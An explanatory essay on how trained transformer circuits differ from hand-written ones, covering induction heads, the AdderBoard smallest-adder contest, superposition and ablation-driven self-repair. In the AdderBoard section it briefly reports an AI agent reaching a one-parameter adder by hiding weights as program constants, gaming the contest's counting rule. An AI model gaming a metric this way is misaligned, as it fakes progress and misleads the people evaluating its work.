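If a trained induction head works like the hand-written circuit, its queries come from the current token, its keys come from a previous-token head, and its values come from the token it attends to. Researchers tested these three predictions on a trained language model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no feed-forward layers.

Causal scrubbing tests whether an explanation of a model is complete. It replaces the activations on every path the explanation calls unimportant with activations from an unrelated text. If the explanation is complete, the model's predictions should be about as good as before.

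The test covered tokens after which induction tends to be useful. The intact model's loss on these was 0.160, which rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated text. The induction heads therefore reduce the loss by 0.053, and the table shows how much of this reduction each explanation preserved.

| What the explanation includes | Queries | Keys | Values | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
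| Simple circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average attention of all first-layer heads to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the token two back, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the full behaviour of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

The simple circuit explains the values well but misses half of what matters in the queries. In the trained model, three first-layer heads often attend to the current token and earlier copies of it, and they add a transformed version of that token's code to the residual stream. The induction heads read both this version and the original.

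The gain from including the token two back is also consistent with the heads responding more strongly when two tokens match than when only one does. After "X A B … X A", a match on "X A" is better evidence that B comes next than a match on A alone.

The last row explains most of the loss by leaving four heads untouched, so it doesn't show what those heads do. A more specific version, which preserves 86%, treats the three heads that attend to copies as if they always attended to the current token when they contribute to the queries.

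Despite its score of 35%, the simple circuit is right that induction heads attend to the token after an earlier copy of the current one. But the trained heads use more sources to find that token than the hand-written heads need, and predictions of this model's loss based on the simple circuit would be far off.

### Three training runs, three circuits

Training sometimes finds a different solution on each run. In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) studied a longer version of induction, in which each answer becomes the next token to look up. Given "C D … B C … A B … A", the model has to go from A to B to C to D. Each input mixes four such chains, and the symbols are random vectors.

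Muşat trained three transformers on this task, each with 12 single-head layers, and all three learned it almost perfectly. He worked out each circuit from the attention patterns and checked it with ablations. In every model, the first useful head joins the two tokens of a pair, as the previous-token head does in the hand-written circuit. The circuits are otherwise very different.

Each of the three trained models uses four heads, and its other eight do nothing useful. Three heads would be enough. In one model, for example, a single head could replace the heads in layers 7 and 11. A correct hand-written circuit with three heads would therefore not exactly match any of the trained models.

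In the study's successful runs, the model had to output every token along the chain. Muşat trained another 64 transformers, with one to eight layers and eight heads per layer, to output only the final token of the same three-step chain. All 64 failed, with errors above 0.7. A model that always output zeros would have an error of about 1, because the components of the symbols have a variance of 1.

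The deeper of these models had more than enough heads for a four-head circuit, and a model that outputs the whole chain can easily drop everything but the last token. The solution should therefore fit, so the failure seems to come from training.

### The smallest transformer that can add

The AdderBoard contest, which Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains, measures the difference in size between hand-coded and trained transformers that do the same task. Entrants try to make the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random test pairs. The model must have an attention layer and write the answer one digit at a time, and the code around it may not do any of the addition. The contest has one list for hand-coded weights and another for weights found by a general-purpose training method.

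The leaderboard grew out of an experiment in which Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest adder they could. One produced a model with 6,080 parameters and the other a model with 1,644. In March 2026, *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026; the second author is Anthropic's AI model) reported a trained model with 57 parameters that got all 10,010 test additions right. The April 2026 leaderboard doesn't include this model, and its smallest trained entry has 62 parameters.

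In October, Ganesan (2026) reported in *Infinity Machine* that an AI agent had designed an even smaller hand-coded adder, with five parameters, from the rules alone. The work took eight minutes and cost about a dollar. This adder also passed all 10,010 tests.

| Date and source | Smallest hand-coded | Smallest trained |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, Zarechnev and Claude | 36–40 | 57 |
| April 2026, Papailiopoulos | 10 | 62 |
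| October 2026, Ganesan | 5 | – |

Zarechnev and Claude use the term "discoverability gap" for the disadvantage of having to find a solution through training instead of knowing it in advance. They put the gap at a factor of 1.43 and said it was closing. By April, the ratio between the two leaderboard records was 6.2, because the hand-coded record had fallen to 10. Such a ratio mostly reflects how much work people have put into each list.

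Earlier impressions of what training can do are also out of date. Several entrants had found that accuracy collapsed below about 800 parameters, but trained models a tenth of that size now score 100%.

### What counts as a parameter

AdderBoard counts each distinct number once, no matter how often the model uses it. It counts learned position codes but not fixed sine and cosine ones. As a result, entrants can lower their parameter count by moving information from the weights into the architecture.

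For example, the ten digit embeddings take 20 parameters when written as a table with two columns. Zarechnev and Claude instead place the digits at equal steps along a circle, which takes only three parameters: the radius, the starting angle and the step size. But someone had to know that a circle would work.

Zarechnev and Claude based parts of the design on larger trained models. An earlier version could use an ellipse, but training produced nearly a circle, with two radii within 0.5% of each other. Another version learned its position codes, with an amplitude of 3.56 and a rise of 0.17 per position. They then fixed these values at 3.5 and 0.15, which removed them from the parameter count. Training did find all 57 remaining parameters from a random start, but the design already contained part of the solution.

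The parameter count for a hand-coded model is just as flexible. In *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, alexlitz writes that their 36-parameter AdderBoard entry has 95 parameters if every non-zero number counts and 36 if identity matrices are excluded. Reusing part of the embedding would reduce the count to 28, and a less standard mix of position encodings would reduce it to about 22. If embeddings were excluded too, the count would be about 12.

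In the session after the five-parameter result, one of Ganesan's agents reached a single parameter in two and a half minutes by rewriting the other four weights as constants in the program code. Ganesan then ruled that constants that act as weights count as parameters, which restored the count to five. The agents had mentioned this loophole when asked about risks.

### Two ways to carry a digit

The 36-parameter adder shows how different a hand-written method can be from anything training would find. It adds without carrying. One head has its ALiBi distance penalty set to $\ln 10$, so its attention weight is divided by ten with each additional token of distance, and these weights serve as place values. The model multiplies each digit by its place value and sums the results, counting the digits it has already written as negative, so the total is always the amount left to write.

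To choose the next digit, the model looks for the $d$ for which $d + 0.5$ is closest to the amount left, measured in units of the current place. Suppose the sum is 9,999,999,999, which the model writes with a leading 0. The amount left is 0.9999999999, and the distances for the candidates 0 and 1 are

$$|0.9999999999 - 0.5| = 0.4999999999, \qquad |0.9999999999 - 1.5| = 0.5000000001$$

The correct digit's score is only 0.0000000002 higher than the next-best score. Because 32-bit numbers store only about seven significant digits, the builder used 64-bit numbers and scaled up the results until the logits were reliably in the right order. The builder doubts that a transformer could feasibly learn this method, partly because such large logits would make training unstable and because hardly anyone trains with 64-bit numbers.

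The trained 57-parameter model keeps the digits separate and uses two feed-forward units to detect carries. With only one such unit, it got 60% of individual tokens right. The model also writes the lowest digit first, so it can compute each carry in the usual order.

### Why training ends up elsewhere

If a builder wants only correct predictions, the right token's score can lead the others by any amount. Training usually minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, and this loss keeps falling after every prediction is correct. In the "aab" model, every prediction is correct at an output scale of 2, but the loss after "aa" is still 0.31, compared with 0.0001 at a scale of 10. Training would therefore keep increasing the scale and any other weight that widens the lead.

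Training also favors using extra evidence. An induction head that matches one token already attends to the right position, so someone setting weights by hand can stop there. If matching a second token makes the prediction a little more confident on average, training will add it. The trained induction heads above are consistent with this, since they use several sources for their queries.

Redundancy is simpler to explain, because training does not push two heads to merge once the error is low. Someone writing weights by hand wants as few heads as possible, since each one is more work to write and check. Muşat's models had 12 layers available and used four heads where three would do. A larger model, with 24 layers and a four-step task, had several paths that carried information between the same positions.

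The most important difference is that training, unlike writing weights by hand, needs a path on which every small step helps. In the induction circuit, the second head reads what the first writes, so neither is useful without the other. Let $u$ be the strength with which the first head writes and $w$ the strength with which the second reads. The correct score is proportional to $uw$, so the benefit of increasing $u$ is proportional to $w$, and vice versa. If both start near zero, a small increase in either one helps very little.

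A toy calculation shows how quickly this gets worse in longer chains. Suppose the benefit is the product of $k$ strengths, which all start at 0.01 and grow at a rate equal to the gradient. Each strength then follows $du/dt = u^{k-1}$, and the time until it reaches 1 is:

| Parts that must work together | Time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 99 |
| 4 | 5,000 |

Real training is more complicated, but this fits what Muşat saw. When the model has to output the whole chain, each additional head improves the result once the earlier ones work, so training can learn the heads one at a time. In the 24-layer model, loss barely improved for 450 passes through the data, then an induction head appeared abruptly, and the heads for later steps followed in order. When only the final token counts, all the heads have to be roughly right before any helps.

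Addition has a similar problem because some necessary steps are rare. For a carry to start in the lowest column and pass through the other nine, the lowest digits must add up to at least 10 and every other pair must add up to exactly 9. This happens in about one in two billion random sums. A builder handles this case with the same rule as any other carry, but a trained model has to learn the rule from examples.

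Zarechnev and Claude therefore started training with many long-carry sums and gradually reduced the share of those sums. About one in ten random starts had learned to add with the earlier mix, and all three did with the new one, though three runs are few and these models had 74 parameters. Changing the examples made one solution much easier to reach without changing which solutions the model could represent.

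### Hand-written parts inside a trained network

A good test of a hand-written head would be to replace a trained head with it and see whether the network still works. This checks the design against everything else in the network that depends on the head, so it is harder to pass than a comparison of attention patterns.

Von Oswald and colleagues compared a trained attention head with a hand-written one in a small model that learns sine waves from ten example points. A feed-forward layer first transforms the points, and the attention head then does a gradient step. In one version, they trained all the weights. In the other, they fixed the head's weights to the hand-written construction and trained only the layers before it. The two versions performed equally well and made similar predictions before and after the attention step.

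Training the other layers with the hand-written head in place is easier than replacing a head in a finished network, because those layers can adapt to it from the beginning. The result shows that the hand-written head is good enough for the job, but not whether it would work with layers that had been trained alongside a different head.

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) added hand-written parts to a language model he had already trained himself. The model used the GPT-2 small design, with 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers. The parts add new associations without replacing anything the model has learned, so they test whether a trained network can use hand-written components, not whether such components match trained ones.

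The simplest addition makes the model predict token B after token A, where both are chosen at random. Oskin sets the input weights of a barely used feed-forward unit to the direction that represents A in that layer, and its output weights to the direction that raises the logit of B. Before the change, B was typically the 578th most likely token after A. Afterwards it was the most likely, and the model's loss on other text rose by only 0.25%.

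The same association was harder to write into attention. Oskin wrote it into one channel of a head, meaning one of the numbers the head carries from position to position. This took eight times the strength and raised the loss by about 10%. The head averages over many positions, which dilutes the signal from A before it reaches the output.

The QK matrix was hard to edit because a trained head already has its own scores, and their typical size differs between heads by orders of magnitude. An added score that barely affects one head can completely dominate another, so Oskin had to set its size relative to the normal spread of each head's scores. This problem never arises in a model with zeroed heads. In the hand-written models above, a score of 12 works for a match because all other scores are close to 0.

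He also built a circuit from two new parts. A head in layer 8 writes a marker where the token "did" occurs, and a feed-forward unit in layer 10 reads the marker and promotes "good". At the marked positions, "good" rose from the 920th most likely token to the third, while elsewhere it fell slightly, from 1,751st to 1,816th.

The marker plays the same role as the scratch space in the hand-written induction circuit, but a trained model has no block of zeros set aside for it, so Oskin used a random direction in the residual stream. This works because the model mostly uses about 175 of its 768 dimensions, and a random direction overlaps only partly with those.

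In another experiment, the circuit had to respond to a token that occurred earlier in the text. Oskin tested it on 24 combinations of tokens. For 96% of them, at least one setting brought the target token into the top ten at the right positions, but only 54% had a setting that did this without raising the loss by more than 10%.

The reading unit was the weak point. In a model written entirely by hand, the unit's input weights would match the marker. In the trained model, the layers in between change the marker's surroundings in ways that Oskin couldn't predict from the weights, so he measured what arrived at layer 10. The target token ranked about five times better where the marker was present than elsewhere when he used measurements from two positions, and about 72 times better when he used the full sample.

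## What the study of one head at a time misses in trained networks

The hand-written models above assign each job to a single head, which does nothing else. In a trained network, a head can do several jobs or share a job with other heads. Removing a head from such a network also changes the outputs of later layers, often in a way that masks much of the effect of the removal.

### Several jobs in one head

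A hand-written head could do two jobs if different tokens had different targets. The query for "ability" could match the key for "interpret", and the query for a line break could match earlier line breaks. The OV matrix could copy each target into a separate part of the residual stream. The jobs wouldn't interfere, because no token triggers both.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a trained head much like this one in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. HeadVis is a tool for viewing a head's behavior across ordinary text. Earlier work had described the head as measuring line width, which it does by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also attends from the second part of a split word to the first, and from "776" to "1" in 1776, because the tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens. These three behaviors cover most of the examples Luger and colleagues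 looked at.

Knowing the head's jobs didn't give the researchers an exact rule for its behavior. When they tried one year after another in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor their analysis of individual examples had revealed this limit.

A head can have opposite effects in two tasks. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes small models that solve several regression tasks at once, ideally with one positive and one negative head for each task. When a model had three heads for two tasks, the third head was negative for one task and positive for the other.

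It is often hard to tell how many jobs a head does. Another head in Haiku selects the right option in multiple-choice questions, but the examples that activate it most include no such questions. In all the examples that Luger and colleagues analyzed, it copies content that the model has marked as relevant. Their best guess is that this is one job, though they aren't fully convinced. Most heads have no accepted description. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which researchers failed to interpret more than 90% of the heads in GPT-2.

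### Matches between different tokens

The hand-written induction head gives a full score to identical tokens and zero to all others. Luger and colleagues found heads that match tokens less strictly. In a poem, one of them attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't occurred before. Its query represents an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the matching key represents a line break after an "ee" sound. Only the QK matrix is fuzzy, since the head then copies the line break just as an ordinary induction head would.

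To write such a head by hand, we could add smaller scores for rhymes to the QK matrix. Suppose an exact match scores 12, a rhyme 9 and anything else 0. With 20 irrelevant positions and one rhyme, the rhyme gets 99.8% of the attention. If the text also contains an exact match, the exact match gets 95% and the rhyme 5%. A test that used only exact repetitions would therefore make this head look like the simple one.

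Other heads in Haiku match words across languages, pair antonyms, or match the first items of two lists. The usual induction score counts only literal repetition, so it misses much of what these heads do.

A match between two tokens can also lower the attention score between them. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that list five cities, one of them foreign, as "all cities in" a country. In 98% of the sentences, one head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The country's query had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of +0.17, so the head's matrices reverse the sign.

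The same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The "a" held information copied from elsewhere in the text, as B does in the hand-written induction circuit, and this can't be seen from the tokens alone.

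### One job shared by several heads

One head can't promote both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" without also promoting the wrong combinations, but two heads can. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* reports training small one-layer models on patterns of this kind. When there were more incompatible patterns than heads, the models stored each pattern across at least two heads. The researchers called this attention-head superposition and advised caution in studying any head in isolation.

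Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explained how a simpler two-head model works. Applied to our example, the first head attends to the current token and adds, say, 5 to the logit of "mind" after "in" and of "bay" after "at". If "keep" is present, the second head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, the second head attends to the current token and subtracts 5 from the same logit. The two heads together therefore add 5 to the logit with "keep" and 0 without it.

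Zeroing the second head changes nothing in sentences that contain "keep", but without that head the model would predict "mind" after every "in". Trained models divide the patterns between the heads less neatly. Once the researchers understood the method, they were no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word for it.

Heads can also share a job by each supporting several answers. Suppose a text mentions something yellow and sour, and the model should predict "lemon". One head attends to "yellow" and the other to "sour":

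| | banana | lemon | vinegar | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head that attends to "yellow" | 3 | 2 | 0 | banana |
| Head that attends to "sour" | 0 | 2 | 3 | vinegar |
| Sum | 3 | 4 | 3 | lemon |

Each head alone gives a different wrong answer a probability of 71%, but together they give the correct answer, "lemon", 58%. Ablation is also confusing here, because removing one head does more harm than removing both. With both heads in place, the logit for "lemon" is 1 higher than that of its closest rival. Removing either head puts it 1 below the top answer, and removing both leaves all three answers tied.

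A single head could produce the same sums by splitting its attention equally between "yellow" and "sour" and writing twice as strongly. Training doesn't necessarily produce this simpler design. *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition* describes a one-layer model that has to identify the pair of special tokens in its input, each a number from 1 to 4. One head attends to 2 if it is present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The other head uses the reverse order, so together they attend to both tokens.

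The order also carries information. If the first head attends to 3, the input can't contain a 2, so that head supports only the pairs (3,1), (3,3) and (3,4). If the second head attends to 4, the input can't contain a 1, so that head supports only (4,2), (4,3) and (4,4). The only pair both heads support is 3 and 4. The model was always right. A commenter pointed out that one sufficiently wide head could do the whole task, and one of the post's writers agreed that this kind of sharing isn't superposition in the strict sense.

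Evidence from language models suggests that some attention features are spread across several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for one attention layer of an 18-layer model, using 100,000 features that could each combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and more features connected seemingly unrelated tokens. Features also seem to be spread across layers, because describing two layers together took about half as many active features as describing them separately.

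*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* found that about 25% of its learned attention units spread over several heads. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), three heads in one layer each contributed noticeably to a feature that depends on "Which" appearing earlier in the text.

These results show that several heads often contribute to one learned feature, but each head might still make sense on its own. In 2026, Luger and colleagues still suspected that some jobs can be seen only by studying several heads together, but they knew of no confirmed example in a real language model.

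Even heads with similar functions can depend on each other. In the small models of *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), heads put only about 0.8 of their attention on the correct token on average. Sharpening one head's attention while the others stayed active often made performance worse, whereas sharper attention improves most of the hand-written models above.

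### Heads with nothing to do

A head that finds no target can fall back on the first token, as the induction heads described earlier do.

The first token suits this role because every position can attend to it. It can attend only to itself, so if every text begins with the same start token, its vector is the same in every text. An idle head therefore adds nearly the same vector everywhere. That vector doesn't have to be close to zero, because later weights can compensate for a constant.

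Average attention patterns can hide the function of such a head. Suppose it finds a match at one position in 20 and gives that match 99% of its attention. At the other positions, it gives 99% to the first token. The first token then gets about 94% on average, so someone who looked only at the average would describe what the head does when it finds no match.

### When later parts make up for a removed head

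The best-known example is indirect object identification in GPT-2 small (completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary"). Wang and colleagues (2023) found three "name-mover" heads that copy the right name to the output, and backup heads that contribute more when those three are removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) saw similar compensation after removing whole attention layers. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might have explained the compensation.

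*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the right name normally leads the wrong one by 2.57 logits in GPT-2 small. Removing all three name-mover heads lowers this lead by only 0.28, or 11%. Removing the eight known backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the heads' separate effects.

Gong and colleagues looked for backups by ranking heads by how much more it matters to remove them once the name movers are gone. A backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they instead began by removing three unrelated heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the method wasn't just detecting that the network had been damaged.

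In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the measurements to individual heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to that logit and removing the head lowers it by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers of several models, but it varied widely from token to token, and some removals raised the correct token's logit.

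Part of the effect comes from the final layer normalization. Let $S$ be the number it divides by before the removal and $S'$ the number afterwards. If no other component changes, the correct logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02. Removing the head then lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5, because normalization enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this as a rough figure.

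Self-repair can also happen without backup components. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that such counterweights explain self-repair in general. A backup should do little until the original signal is nearly gone, whereas a counterweight should always respond in proportion to the signal.

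They weakened the main signal in steps while four language models judged statements true or false. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those acted as counterweights. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses in between fairly well ($R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91). In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test fit the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

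This is good evidence that much of the apparent repair was already present, though not that all of it was. Three of the ten heads didn't fit this explanation, and the main experiment covered only one task and only components chosen for their links to words about truth.

The amount of repair also depends on model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed enough heads from each of six Pythia models to take away 0.5 logits of direct support for the correct name. They also measured how much later heads called copy-suppression heads reduce the correct name's lead in the intact model.

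| | 410 million parameters | 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct support removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Resulting fall in the lead | −0.05 (a slight rise) | 0.38 |
| Suppression in the intact model | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The smaller model has more suppression to release, and releasing it can hide more damage from ablation. Other mechanisms also contribute to the repair. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 of this, the combined response of all other heads and feed-forward layers supplied 0.51, and normalization accounted for most of the rest. On this task, ablation is most misleading in small models, which researchers often study because they have fewer parts.

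Rushing and Nanda mention that previous-token and induction heads, the ones people most often write by hand, don't seem to be repaired, though they did not test this systematically.

### What to put in a removed head's place

Besides zero and mean ablation, researchers use resample ablation, which gives later layers the head's output on another text. Ahmad and colleagues put all three on one scale. For a pair of opposite prompts, let $m$ be the midpoint between the two normal values of a component and $\Delta$ the value on the opposite prompt minus the value on the current one. Replacing the component's value with $v$ then gives a "dose" of

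$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the signal intact, 0 removes it and −1 turns it into the signal for the opposite answer. Suppose a component normally has the value 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones. On a true statement, the replacements have these doses:

| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 |
| Mean | 4 | 0 |
| Resample from a true statement | 5 | 1 |
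| Resample from a false statement | 3 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −4 |

Here, zero ablation sends a "false" signal four times as strong as normal, so it would make the model more confident in the right answer when the statement is false. The "aab" model doesn't have this problem because its values are +1 and −1, and zero is halfway between them.

Idle heads cause a similar problem. If a head usually adds the same vector and later layers have adapted to it, zeroing the head removes a constant they depend on. Mean ablation mostly preserves that constant.

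Zeroing a head also disturbs normalization more than mean ablation or resampling does. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. Zeroing amplified the remaining logits every time, mean ablation 98.75% of the time, and resampling 90.66% of the time. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization factor fixed.

The alternatives have drawbacks too. A head's mean output can be a vector that the head never produces, such as 0 when its outputs are +1 and −1. Using the mean also doesn't give every prompt a dose of 0, because the midpoint differs between pairs. Resampling supplies a real output, but it may add unrelated information, and the result depends on which text the output came from. Averaging the results over many texts is more reliable than using one replacement.

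### Why one surviving head isn't a hand-built model

Keeping one head of a trained network and zeroing the rest differs from building that head alone, even though the head's weights are the same. The hand-built model has no other parts that depend on the output of more heads, while the trained network has later layers whose weights were learned with every head active.

Suppose the head's output has length 1 and the rest of the stream has length 3 at a right angle to it. The whole stream then has length $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. If we zero everything else, the length falls to 1, and normalization makes the head's output about 3.2 times as large as before. Later layers may never have received such a strong signal in training. They also lose the other directions in the stream that normally determine how they use it.

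Rushing and Nanda warn that models can behave erratically when an ablation produces internal values that no text could produce. If the remaining head is in a later layer, its input also changes, just as the hand-written induction head turns into an averaging head without its partner. The experiment can show what the head does in a damaged network, but this may have little to do with what it does in the intact one.

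### Where trained parts are easier to separate

Trained heads aren't always this tangled. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a symbolic version of the name task. Each input contains two different names, then one of them again, and the model must predict the other. A one-layer model with two heads of width 4, and no feed-forward layers or normalization, always predicted the correct name. A one-head model gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%.

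A simple hand-written solution uses two heads. One attends equally to the first two names and adds 1 to the logit of each, while the other attends to the repeated name and subtracts 1 from its logit. If "John" is the repeated name, the sum is 1 for "Mary" and 0 for every other name. Neither head alone can pick "Mary", because the first leaves two names tied and the second leaves every name except "John" tied.

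The trained heads use a similar division. One mostly writes the sum of the two names' directions, and the other mostly writes the right name's direction minus the wrong one's, so the wrong name cancels when the two outputs are added. The division isn't perfect, since the second head also writes some of the sum.

GPT-2 small uses at least 11 heads for the last step alone, counting the name movers and their backups, and other heads have to identify the repeated name first. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models are more complex because those models learn many tasks at once. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in size and in the form of their input. The tiny model had to handle only six names and two sentence patterns, and every training batch contained all 60 possible inputs, so its perfect score doesn't show whether it could handle new names or other sentences.

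Training on a narrow task doesn't guarantee a single mechanism either. A model with two layers of one head each also solved the task, but it did so by composing the two heads. Accuracy fell by about 100 percentage points when Adhikari removed the first layer's contribution to the second layer's queries, by 93 points for the second layer's values, and by 27 points for its keys.

Gao and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which most weights must be zero. Each part connects to only a few others, as in hand-written matrices, so the circuit for a task is easier to isolate. But greater sparsity makes a model of a given size less capable.
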